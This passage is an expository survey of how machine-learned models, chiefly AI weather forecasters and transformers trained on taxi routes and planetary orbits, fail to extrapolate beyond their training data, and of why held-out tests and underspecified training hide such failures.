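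Tropical cyclones range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centers. The team took ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every snapshot of the global atmosphere in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. As a control, a second dataset kept all the strong storms and left out the same number of other snapshots, chosen at random. Two more datasets left out strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. The team trained five networks on each of these four datasets and five on the full data, 25 in all.

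It then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 by ERA5's standards, with pressures below 970 hPa. The networks fitted to the full data and those fitted to the control data forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it somewhat. The networks fitted without strong tropical storms did much worse. In their forecasts, the storms began to intensify, but the intensification slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the fitting data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

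The result was different when the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin. These networks forecast that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on all the data.

The networks had therefore learned something about how strong tropical cyclones develop that they could use in another ocean. They could instead have tied strong storms to particular places, because the inputs implicitly identify the location. However, the networks could not learn from weaker storms how a strong one develops. The fitting data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of the test storms, but these did not help, because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air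 masses, whereas tropical cyclones are driven by heat released when water vapor condenses.

The team also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a tropical cyclone, the pressure force toward the center should roughly balance the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the circling air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV.$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed around the center, $r$ the distance from it, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a number that depends on latitude. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. The forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the center, even when the network had been trained on strong storms and predicted their intensity well. A network can forecast well without reproducing the underlying physical law, just as some networks predict orbits without reproducing Newton's law.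 Checking this balance would not have distinguished the networks that could forecast Category 5 storms from those that couldn't.

The experiment tested one model on one kind of weather, and the test storms were much stronger than any in the training data. Sun and his co-authors expected other machine-learned models to fail similarly because those models learn in much the same way, but they called this speculation.

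### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on records that had actually occurred. It also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather run on operational data. Each of these models makes a single forecast instead of an ensemble.

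The team defined records separately for each grid cell and calendar month. If $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature in cell $s$ at time $t$, the heat record for month $m$ is

$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\in m,\;1979\text{–}2017}x_{s,t}.$$

A temperature counted as record-breaking if it exceeded this value in the test year. For 2020, ERA5 contained 162,751 record-breaking cases of heat over land outside Antarctica, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. One heatwave can produce thousands of cases because it covers many neighboring cells and lasts for days.

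Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models did better on wind. For record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records. HRES's error for cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and HRES underestimated the largest heat and wind extremes only mildly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models had a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most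 extreme values in the training data.

### Why the average score hides errors on records

The 162,751 heat records made up about 0.09% of all the land temperatures in the 2020 test. Suppose that records are 0.1% of cases and that two models have the following typical errors, measured as root mean square errors:

| | Share of cases | Learned model | Physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 99.9% | 1.8 °C | 2.0 °C |
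| Records | 0.1% | 4.0 °C | 3.0 °C |
| All weather | 100% | 1.80 °C | 2.00 °C |

The learned model's overall error is

$$\sqrt{0.999\times1.8^2+0.001\times4.0^2}\approx1.80.$$

The learned model is a third worse than the other model on record-breaking events, but its overall score is still 10% better. Its typical error on those events would have to reach about 28 °C before the two models tied overall. A larger test with the same share of record-breaking events would give the same result.

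Sun and colleagues' networks fitted without strong storms scored about as well on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1–2 storms as those fitted to all the data. Anyone choosing by those scores could have picked a model that forecasts a moderate storm when a Category 5 storm is developing. Randomly splitting the data into fitting and test cases wouldn't expose this failure either, because both sets can contain similarly extreme storms, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out.

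### Whether the comparison on records was fair

Other researchers have disputed how much the comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows about extrapolation. One objection is that the learned models were trained to minimize squared error, which leads a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and that average is less extreme than many of the outcomes.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that forecast errors can grow with the margin by which a record is broken even when the forecast of the average is perfect, so growing errors are not enough to show a limit on extrapolation. Suppose the record is 40 °C and, given the information available on Monday, Wednesday's temperature is normally distributed around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The best forecast of the average is then 38 °C. When the record is broken, the temperature averages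 41.05 °C, so the forecast is 3.05 °C too low on average. When the record is broken by at least 2 °C, the forecast is 4.75 °C too low on average.

The argument doesn't explain why HRES did better, though. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that HRES simulates a single possible course of the weather and so doesn't shrink toward the average. But in the example, a run drawn at random from the same distribution would also average 38 °C when the record is broken, and its random variation would make its typical error larger. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about the particular day, a tendency to run warm, or an easier target.

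There is evidence that HRES had an easier target than the learned models. Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 to pick the records and to score the main learned models, but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather. This is common practice because it avoids penalizing a model for differences between datasets, but the temperatures that set records in ERA5 were slightly less extreme in the operational data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. The learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when all models were scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all were scored against the operational data. For wind, HRES was more accurate on observed records with either dataset, so that part of the original finding is stronger.

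Zhang and his co-authors had anticipated some of these objections. They compared HRES with the operational versions of the learned models using only operational data, and HRES still performed better. It also performed better when they selected cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, which avoids selecting cases by their outcome. These checks make it hard to dismiss the whole result as an artifact, but the temperature results depend too much on the choice of data to establish that the learned models are generally unable to extrapolate.

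### Learned ensembles

Newer learned models produce ensembles and are trained to predict the whole range of possible outcomes, so they can assign a 20% chance to a record even when their average forecast is below it. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble extrapolating because they use the same historical data. The two later studies tested this on weather in 2022.

Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of record heat from two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because weather services normally correct a model's output before issuing a forecast. The correction adjusted the ensemble's average and spread using its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

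| | Physics-based ensemble | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records for each one expected, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in probability score for records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The last row shows the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probability and outcome. It covers every case, so a model can't improve its score by predicting records everywhere.

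These results show that physical equations don't guarantee good forecasts of extremes. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. After a simple correction with a handful of coefficients per location, the physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the learned models, but it then predicted them too often.

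The results here also depended on the reference data. ERA5 and the operational data contained 622,799 and 795,818 record cases for 2022, but only 317,268 were in both. The two learned ensembles clearly beat the physics-based one when scored against the operational data, which their builders had used in the last stage of fitting, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provided a more independent check. On these, WeatherNext 2's probability score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half. About half of the station records were still hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

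Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four machine-learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind, including temperatures far beyond the old record. Their score penalizes errors only in the part of the forecast beyond a threshold. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the heat record, and 55% to 62% better when the threshold was two standard deviations above the record. The standard deviation here is that of the month's hottest temperature from year to year.

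Most of the gain in the second result came from cases in which such extreme heat did not occur. The physics-based ensemble predicted this heat about eight times as often as ERA5 recorded it. On the only 28 cases that went that far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse by a score of the whole forecast. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't show that a model can extrapolate to unprecedented heat when it comes. The evidence for cold is better. Two days ahead, all four learned ensembles had smaller errors than the physics-based ensemble on the 203 cases of equally extreme cold. The results for wind were mixed, and one smaller learned model was consistently worse than the physics-based ensemble.

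A local record is also a weaker test of extrapolation than the removed-storm experiment, because a temperature London has never had may be common in Madrid, and a network fitted to global data can learn from Madrid. Zhang and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because the rainfall resembled past extremes elsewhere. So success on local records is compatible with the failure Sun and colleagues found when they removed strong storms everywhere. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and suggest removing extreme events from the fitting data to study how much a model relies on them.

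The newer models predict a tropical cyclone's location better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated peak winds in forecasts for the first several days, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational data on average. A storm's path depends largely on the surrounding winds, which are seldom unusual, so a network has many examples to learn from. Unusual paths may be harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

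### Simulated extremes and hybrid models

Giving rare events more weight during training can help a network learn from the few examples it has, but it doesn't help with events that have no examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes, because physics-based climate models can generate many plausible events beyond the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model instead. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the model turned it toward the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

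A network fitted to simulated storms may also learn the simulator's errors, and fitting it further on better data may not fully remove them. FGN's builders fitted it first to ERA5, which underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and then to the operational data, where those winds are stronger. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's storms were still closer in strength to those in ERA5 than to those in the operational data, though they didn't test whether the first round of fitting was the cause.

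Hybrid models such as NeuralGCM use physical equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and neural networks for other processes. They might extrapolate better because the equations still apply beyond the training data, but the learned parts could fail there. Sun and colleagues caution against assuming an improvement without a test. Their results also give reason to doubt that simply adding a physical constraint would help, since the networks that forecast Category 5 storms well violated the wind balance about as much as those that failed.

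## Route and orbit predictors checked against a known map and a known law

Researchers can check a weather network against a few physical equations, such as the wind balance in a cyclone, but they have no complete description of the atmosphere to compare it with. They can check models of simpler systems more fully, because a street map lists every legal turn in a city and Newton's law of gravitation gives the force on every planet.

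In 2024 and 2025, researchers led by Keyon Vafa fitted neural networks to taxi routes and planetary orbits. The networks predicted unseen cases almost perfectly but did badly on tests of whether they had learned the street map or the law of gravity. In later studies, researchers found a nearly complete map inside one of the route networks and questioned whether the orbit tests had measured what the network had learned.

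### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started from the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. The taxi records didn't include the routes, so the team generated them as shortest routes, as shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, or as random walks. They wrote each route as a sequence containing the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions and an end marker.

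The team trained a separate transformer on each set of routes. A transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The team did not give the transformers the map.

For origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the transformers' routes were valid. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The transformers' top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100% of the time.

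A model can predict next turns well without distinguishing one place from another. Suppose a driver can go north or east from both intersection A and intersection B. One block east of A, the driver can turn north, but one block east of B, the driver can only continue east. A model that confuses A with B will still give a legal next turn at both. Only a longer route distinguishes them, because "east, then north" is legal from A but not from B.

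Vafa and his co-authors built two tests on this idea. The distinction test gives the model one route that ends at A and another that ends at B, and checks whether it accepts "east, then north" only after the first. The compression test gives it two routes that reach A on the way to the same destination, and checks whether it accepts the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The cutoff can affect the result, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test without such "sensitive threshold parameters".

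The team also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a valid route to the destination.

| | Fitted to shortest routes | Fitted to random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: share of the model's distinctions that were correct | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: share of true distinctions the model made | 0.20 | 1.00 |
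| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

One row is unfair to the shortest-route model, because even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, and so would miss many true distinctions. The model scored only 0.10 on the compression test, which doesn't have this problem because the shortest way onward from A is the same however the driver got there.

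When the team replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, 66% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, and $0.99^{38}\approx0.68$, so about 68% of routes of that length would have had no detour. This rough estimate suggests that almost any detour made a route invalid. This was covariate shift, because the detours changed the mix of positions from which the model had to continue, while the streets stayed the same.

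### The reconstructed map and the map inside the network

To see what map the random-walk model's routes implied, the team generated routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations. A program drew the streets those routes required. It kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, but it had to add many streets that don't exist. Some were labeled northwest but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers across several blocks.

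As a control, Vafa and his co-authors added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's than the transformer's map was, so the transformer's errors were not just random. The team concluded that the transformer's representation of the city was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion about the same random-walk model after looking for a pattern of internal values corresponding to each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from these patterns at least 90% of the time on unseen routes. Simple formulas fitted to the internal values also gave the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves.

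Such a pattern could exist without affecting the model's output, so they tested this by replacing the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another one near the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections tested, the model chose the turn that leads from the new position to the destination in more than half of the trials. This is good evidence that the model uses the map to choose turns.

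Beckmann and his co-authors attribute the illegal turns to errors in tracking the taxi's position on the map. The network packs the patterns for thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal space, so they overlap. When the pattern for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the share of successful routes from 63.1% to 71.9% in a severe detour test, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

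This kind of error is most common when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in the routes used for fitting. The control with random errors could produce a better map, even though the transformer had a good one inside, because the control's errors were spread evenly while the transformer's were concentrated in unfamiliar situations. Unfamiliar destinations may not be the whole explanation, though, because Vafa's team got similarly incoherent maps when it sampled origins and destinations the same way as for fitting.

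The new study also shows that the compression score depends heavily on how reliably the model can continue a long route. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and his co-authors inspected, the model had correctly identified the shared intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination further away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still identified the shared intersection correctly in 99.8% of cases. Reliability on long routes matters to a driver, but a low score doesn't show that the model has no map.

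The original criticism of the shortest-route model holds up. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections at the same standard, though the model encoded the rough direction of the destination. Vafa's team had reported reading the current intersection correctly from this model in 91% of examples. Both figures may be right, because the methods differed and an average over examples gives more weight to busy intersections.

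### Routes and training methods that improve the map

Predicting shortest routes requires little knowledge of the streets those routes avoid. Random walks include wrong turns and detours, so predicting them requires more of the map. The random-walk dataset was also about 40 times as large as the shortest-route dataset, which could explain part of the difference. But the dataset of shortest routes on altered maps was over a third as large as the random-walk dataset, and the model trained on it still encoded only 17.1% of intersections well. The type of route therefore seems to matter as well as the amount of data.

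Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, instead changed the training task so that the network also learns to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next turn. This encourages it to keep a compact summary of the taxi's location, because it must make that prediction without access to the whole route.

On the random-walk data, this raised the compression score from 0.65 with ordinary training to 0.71. It also raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95% with random detours at 75% of turns. Predicting several turns at once also produced 95% valid routes but didn't improve the compression score. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes over the data instead of one.

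Beckmann and his co-authors compared the two training methods on smaller networks of equal size. The share of streets they could recover from the network rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

### Planetary orbits and the force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar check on planetary motion. A foundation model is one that people adapt to new tasks after its initial training. The team trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions.

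On unseen systems, the predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Their average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the previous position. But astronomers could predict orbits accurately before Newton's law of gravity, because Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses. The team wanted to know whether the transformer had also learned about gravity.

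The inductive bias probe gives a model many small new tasks and tests how it generalizes from each. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, so the model's predictions for other cases depend partly on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others.

In the street example, one could assign 0 or 1 to every intersection at random, adapt the model to 100 labeled routes, and have it label other routes. One would then repeat this with new random labels. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label predicted for route $x$ after adaptation to dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the intersection where the route ends, the two quantities of interest are

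$$P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

If a model organizes routes by intersection, it should always give two routes to intersection A the same label, and it should give a route to A and a route to B different labels about half the time. Vafa and colleagues ran this version of the test on a game in which a marker moves along a line of five positions. They rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although its preferred next move was always legal.

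The labels for the orbits were random linear functions of the quantities in Newton's theory, such as a planet's relative position and velocity. The adapted transformer often gave similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

The team then adapted the transformer to a specific task from physics, predicting the gravitational force between a planet and its star. Newton's law is

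$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, the team supplied the true force at 1% of the positions, and the transformer's predictions for the rest were poor. After adapting it to thousands of other systems, the team used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including

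$$F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad F\propto\sin\!\Big(r+8569.2+\frac1{m_1}\Big).$$

The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses and positions. So the search worked, and the transformer's predictions didn't follow the law. But a search program returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well, so the five formulas don't show that the transformer used five laws of its own.

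### Whether the orbits contained enough information

The simple method had an advantage over the transformer because it received the masses. A planet's acceleration is

$$a=\frac{F}{m_1}=\frac{G\,m_2}{r^2},$$

so its own mass cancels out. The simulations also left out the pull between planets. Two planets that start in the same place at the same speed therefore follow practically the same path, even if one is ten times heavier and feels ten times the force. The transformer had almost no way to infer a planet's mass from the orbits, and no reason to represent it.

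Missing information about mass can't explain the whole failure. Vafa and his co-authors partly compensated for it by including two known forces from each test system in the adaptation data. For one planet, $Fr^2$ is constant, so a model that had learned the inverse-square rule could have worked out the other forces. The researchers also fitted a transformer to pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses, but the formula search still returned an incorrect law, $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$.

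### Whether adaptation destroyed what the model had learned

A failed probe can also mean that adaptation overwrote useful structure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer's weights unchanged, fitting only a linear formula to read a physical quantity from the network's internal values. On systems outside the training range, the formula's readings had a correlation above 0.90 with the inverse-square pattern. After adaptation, the correlation was about 0.05. The adapted network had discarded changing quantities such as distance and speed, and relied on constants such as mass.

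This is strong evidence that a failed adaptation doesn't prove the structure was never there. It is weaker evidence that the transformer had learned Newton's law, because the inputs contain the positions, and a network can calculate distance from those without any knowledge of gravity. A successful readout also doesn't show that the network uses the quantity to predict orbits. Beckmann and his colleagues had better evidence for the street map because editing the taxi's encoded position changed its next turn.

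Adaptation can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues found that fully adapting networks that had predicted a simulated supernova poorly still gave fairly accurate estimates of the explosion's energy. The probe's result is useful to people who plan to adapt a model, because they need it to perform well afterwards, even if the result is weak evidence about the original network.

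Vafa's team also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to estimate the rest. Most of the estimates were poor. These models can state Newton's law when asked, so in this test they failed to recognize that it applied.

### Ellipses, forces and the length of the history

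Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for reasons why the transformer had not learned the force law. One was the way positions were represented in its input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and let the network learn a separate representation for each bin. These representations started from random values, so those of neighboring bins were initially no more alike than those of distant bins. After training, the best linear fit from the representations to the true coordinates explained only about 86% of the coordinates' variation. Errors in position make it harder to calculate distance, and therefore force.

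Liu and his co-authors used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up. Predictions improved, but the network still learned ellipses more precisely than forces. Changing the number of past positions it could use altered this result.

For short time steps of length $\Delta t$, the force law gives a planet's next position from its last two:

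$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}(\Delta t)^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward a star of mass $M$. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse directly, so training favors calculating the bend. With 100 positions, the network can instead fit the ellipse and continue along it.

Liu and his co-authors found this difference inside their networks. In the network given two positions, a linear readout explained about 99.9% of the variation in force but only about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's measurements. In the network given 100 positions, the figures were about 90% for force and 99.8% for the ellipse. The network with the longer history also predicted future positions more accurately, because noise in any one position affected it less. The network that represents force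 less well would therefore score higher on a test that measures only accuracy on such orbits.

The two-position solution depends on every star having the same mass, as in Liu's data, but the masses in Vafa's data varied tenfold. A heavier star bends the path more, so when the mass is unknown, a network would need at least three positions to measure the bend and predict the next position.

Other training methods also seem to lead to Kepler's regularities. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network fitted to simulated positions and velocities. Its internal frequencies followed Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and the time a planet takes to complete it, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 (the exact value is −1.5). That relation follows from Newton's law, but it doesn't give the force at each point.

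Kepler's laws and Newton's predict the same path for a single undisturbed planet, so no amount of held-out data from such orbits could show which a network had learned. Their predictions would differ if a passing star pushed the planet onto a new orbit. Two steps after the push, a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would still be using mostly positions from the old orbit, while one that uses just the last two would have only positions from the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces will work better in unfamiliar situations.

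## Why tests on held-out data did not show these faults

The earlier examples have the same problem as the held-out orbits, though in a less clear-cut form. A held-out test can reveal a dependency only if it fails in some of the held-out cases. Those cases usually come from the same source and period as the fitting data, with the same recording habits and the same policy for treating people.

The X-ray networks' test images had the same hospitals' tokens as the training images, and asthma patients had received the same extra care in both the training and test sets of pneumonia records. The sepsis test counted alerts that came only after doctors' orders. The taxi network's test routes contained no detours, and record heat was too rare in the weather test to affect the average.

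Even tests on later data miss these faults if the relevant change has not yet happened. Google's flu model and the mortgage default model both passed such tests, but Google's test season was another ordinary winter, and lenders in 1999 still screened borrowers much as they had in 1998.

Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If a model is wrong for 10% of cases, the 95% margin of error on its measured error rate is about

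$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{n}},$$

or 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 test cases and 0.19 with 100,000. Suppose the model's error rate in use is 25%. The larger test gives a range of about 9.8% to 10.2%, which is more precise but just as wrong about the model's use. A larger test does supply more examples of rare groups, such as record temperatures, but this only helps if someone scores those groups separately.

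### Rules that agree on every case seen

A held-out test also can't show which of two rules is better if they agree on all its cases. Suppose a bakery wants a camera to recognize rye bread. In its 10,000 photographs, every rye loaf is dark and oval, and every other loaf is pale and round. One rule classifies dark loaves as rye, and another classifies oval loaves as rye. Both are right for all 10,000 photographs, however the bakery splits them into training and test sets. If the bakery then starts selling a dark, round wheat loaf, the color rule will classify it as rye, but the shape rule won't.

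When the crate and the gauge disagreed about bruised apples at the first plant, the crate was right more often, which gave grounds for relying on the crate. But color and shape never disagree in the bakery's photographs, so the rule a fitting procedure returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers it starts from.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A fitting procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that have about the same held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the fitting data has to include the misleading relation. The asthma rule was a structural failure, so refitting the model to the same records would probably have produced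 it again.

Even a short formula can be underspecified. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows roughly as

$$I(t)\approx I_0\,e^{(\beta-1/D)t},$$

so the early data determine only the difference $\beta-1/D$. Take $\beta=0.2$ with $D=10$, and $\beta=0.6$ with $D=2$. Both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day and fit the early weeks equally well. But at the peak, the first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at once, and the second predicts 1.5%. Holding back some of the early weeks wouldn't help anyone choose between them, whereas a medical study of how long people stay infectious would.

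### Networks that differ only in their random seed

To detect underspecification in larger models, D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same type of network to the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of fitting. They then compared the networks on stress tests, each designed to check a particular behavior.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They stress-tested the networks on heavily distorted versions of the standard test photographs and on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

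| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A network two standard deviations above the average would classify about 24% of pixelated images correctly, compared with about 15% for a network two standard deviations below it. The standard test showed almost none of this difference, and a network's rank on that test had no clear relation to its rank on the distorted images.

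However, all 50 networks lost most of their accuracy on pixelated images. They shared a loss of 56 points, far larger than the differences between them, and on ObjectNet they differed very little. The experiment shows that a held-out test can't be used to pick the most robust of several similar networks, but choosing the best seed would have recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues think varying more than the seed would reveal larger differences.

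In a second experiment, which resembles the sepsis case, the team used records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It trained three types of neural network, each with five random seeds. On held-out patients, the 15 networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that is higher when a network catches more cases with fewer false alarms.

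The researchers then altered the test records by moving each patient's data to a different time of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Hospitals test most patients' kidneys in a routine morning round, so a test at another hour may mean that a doctor is worried. The networks did worse on the altered records, and their scores differed more from one another. Two networks of the same type that differed only in their random seed responded very differently, and the alerts that changed in one were mostly for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

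In a preliminary check, a network fitted without the time of day did just as well on held-out patients. The builders could therefore have removed the dependency on the clock without hurting held-out performance, but the held-out test gave them no reason to do so.

### The accuracy-on-the-line dispute

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models usually keep their accuracy ranking when the data change, which suggests that held-out accuracy is a reasonable guide to accuracy elsewhere. The team fitted more than 3,000 models, from logistic regressions to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they fitted models to one and measured their accuracy on held-out cases from it and on cases from the other.

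| Fitted on | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, networks first fitted to ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
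| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, networks fitted from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The points fell close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}).$$

With $a=0$ and $b=0.7$, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data drops to 82%, and one with 95% drops to 88%, so the better model stays ahead. When models follow this line, held-out accuracy is useful for ranking them, but it shouldn't be taken as the accuracy to expect in use. The pooled X-ray network, for instance, lost accuracy in Indiana but still beat the other two.

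Miller's result is partly compatible with underspecification. Miller's models ranged from weak to excellent, and a line can fit well across that range even if models with nearly equal held-out accuracy differ somewhat elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues compared only models with nearly equal held-out accuracy. In another of their experiments, 1,000 linear formulas predicted eye pressure from genes about equally well for British people. The formulas' ranking on British test cases had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on a non-British group.

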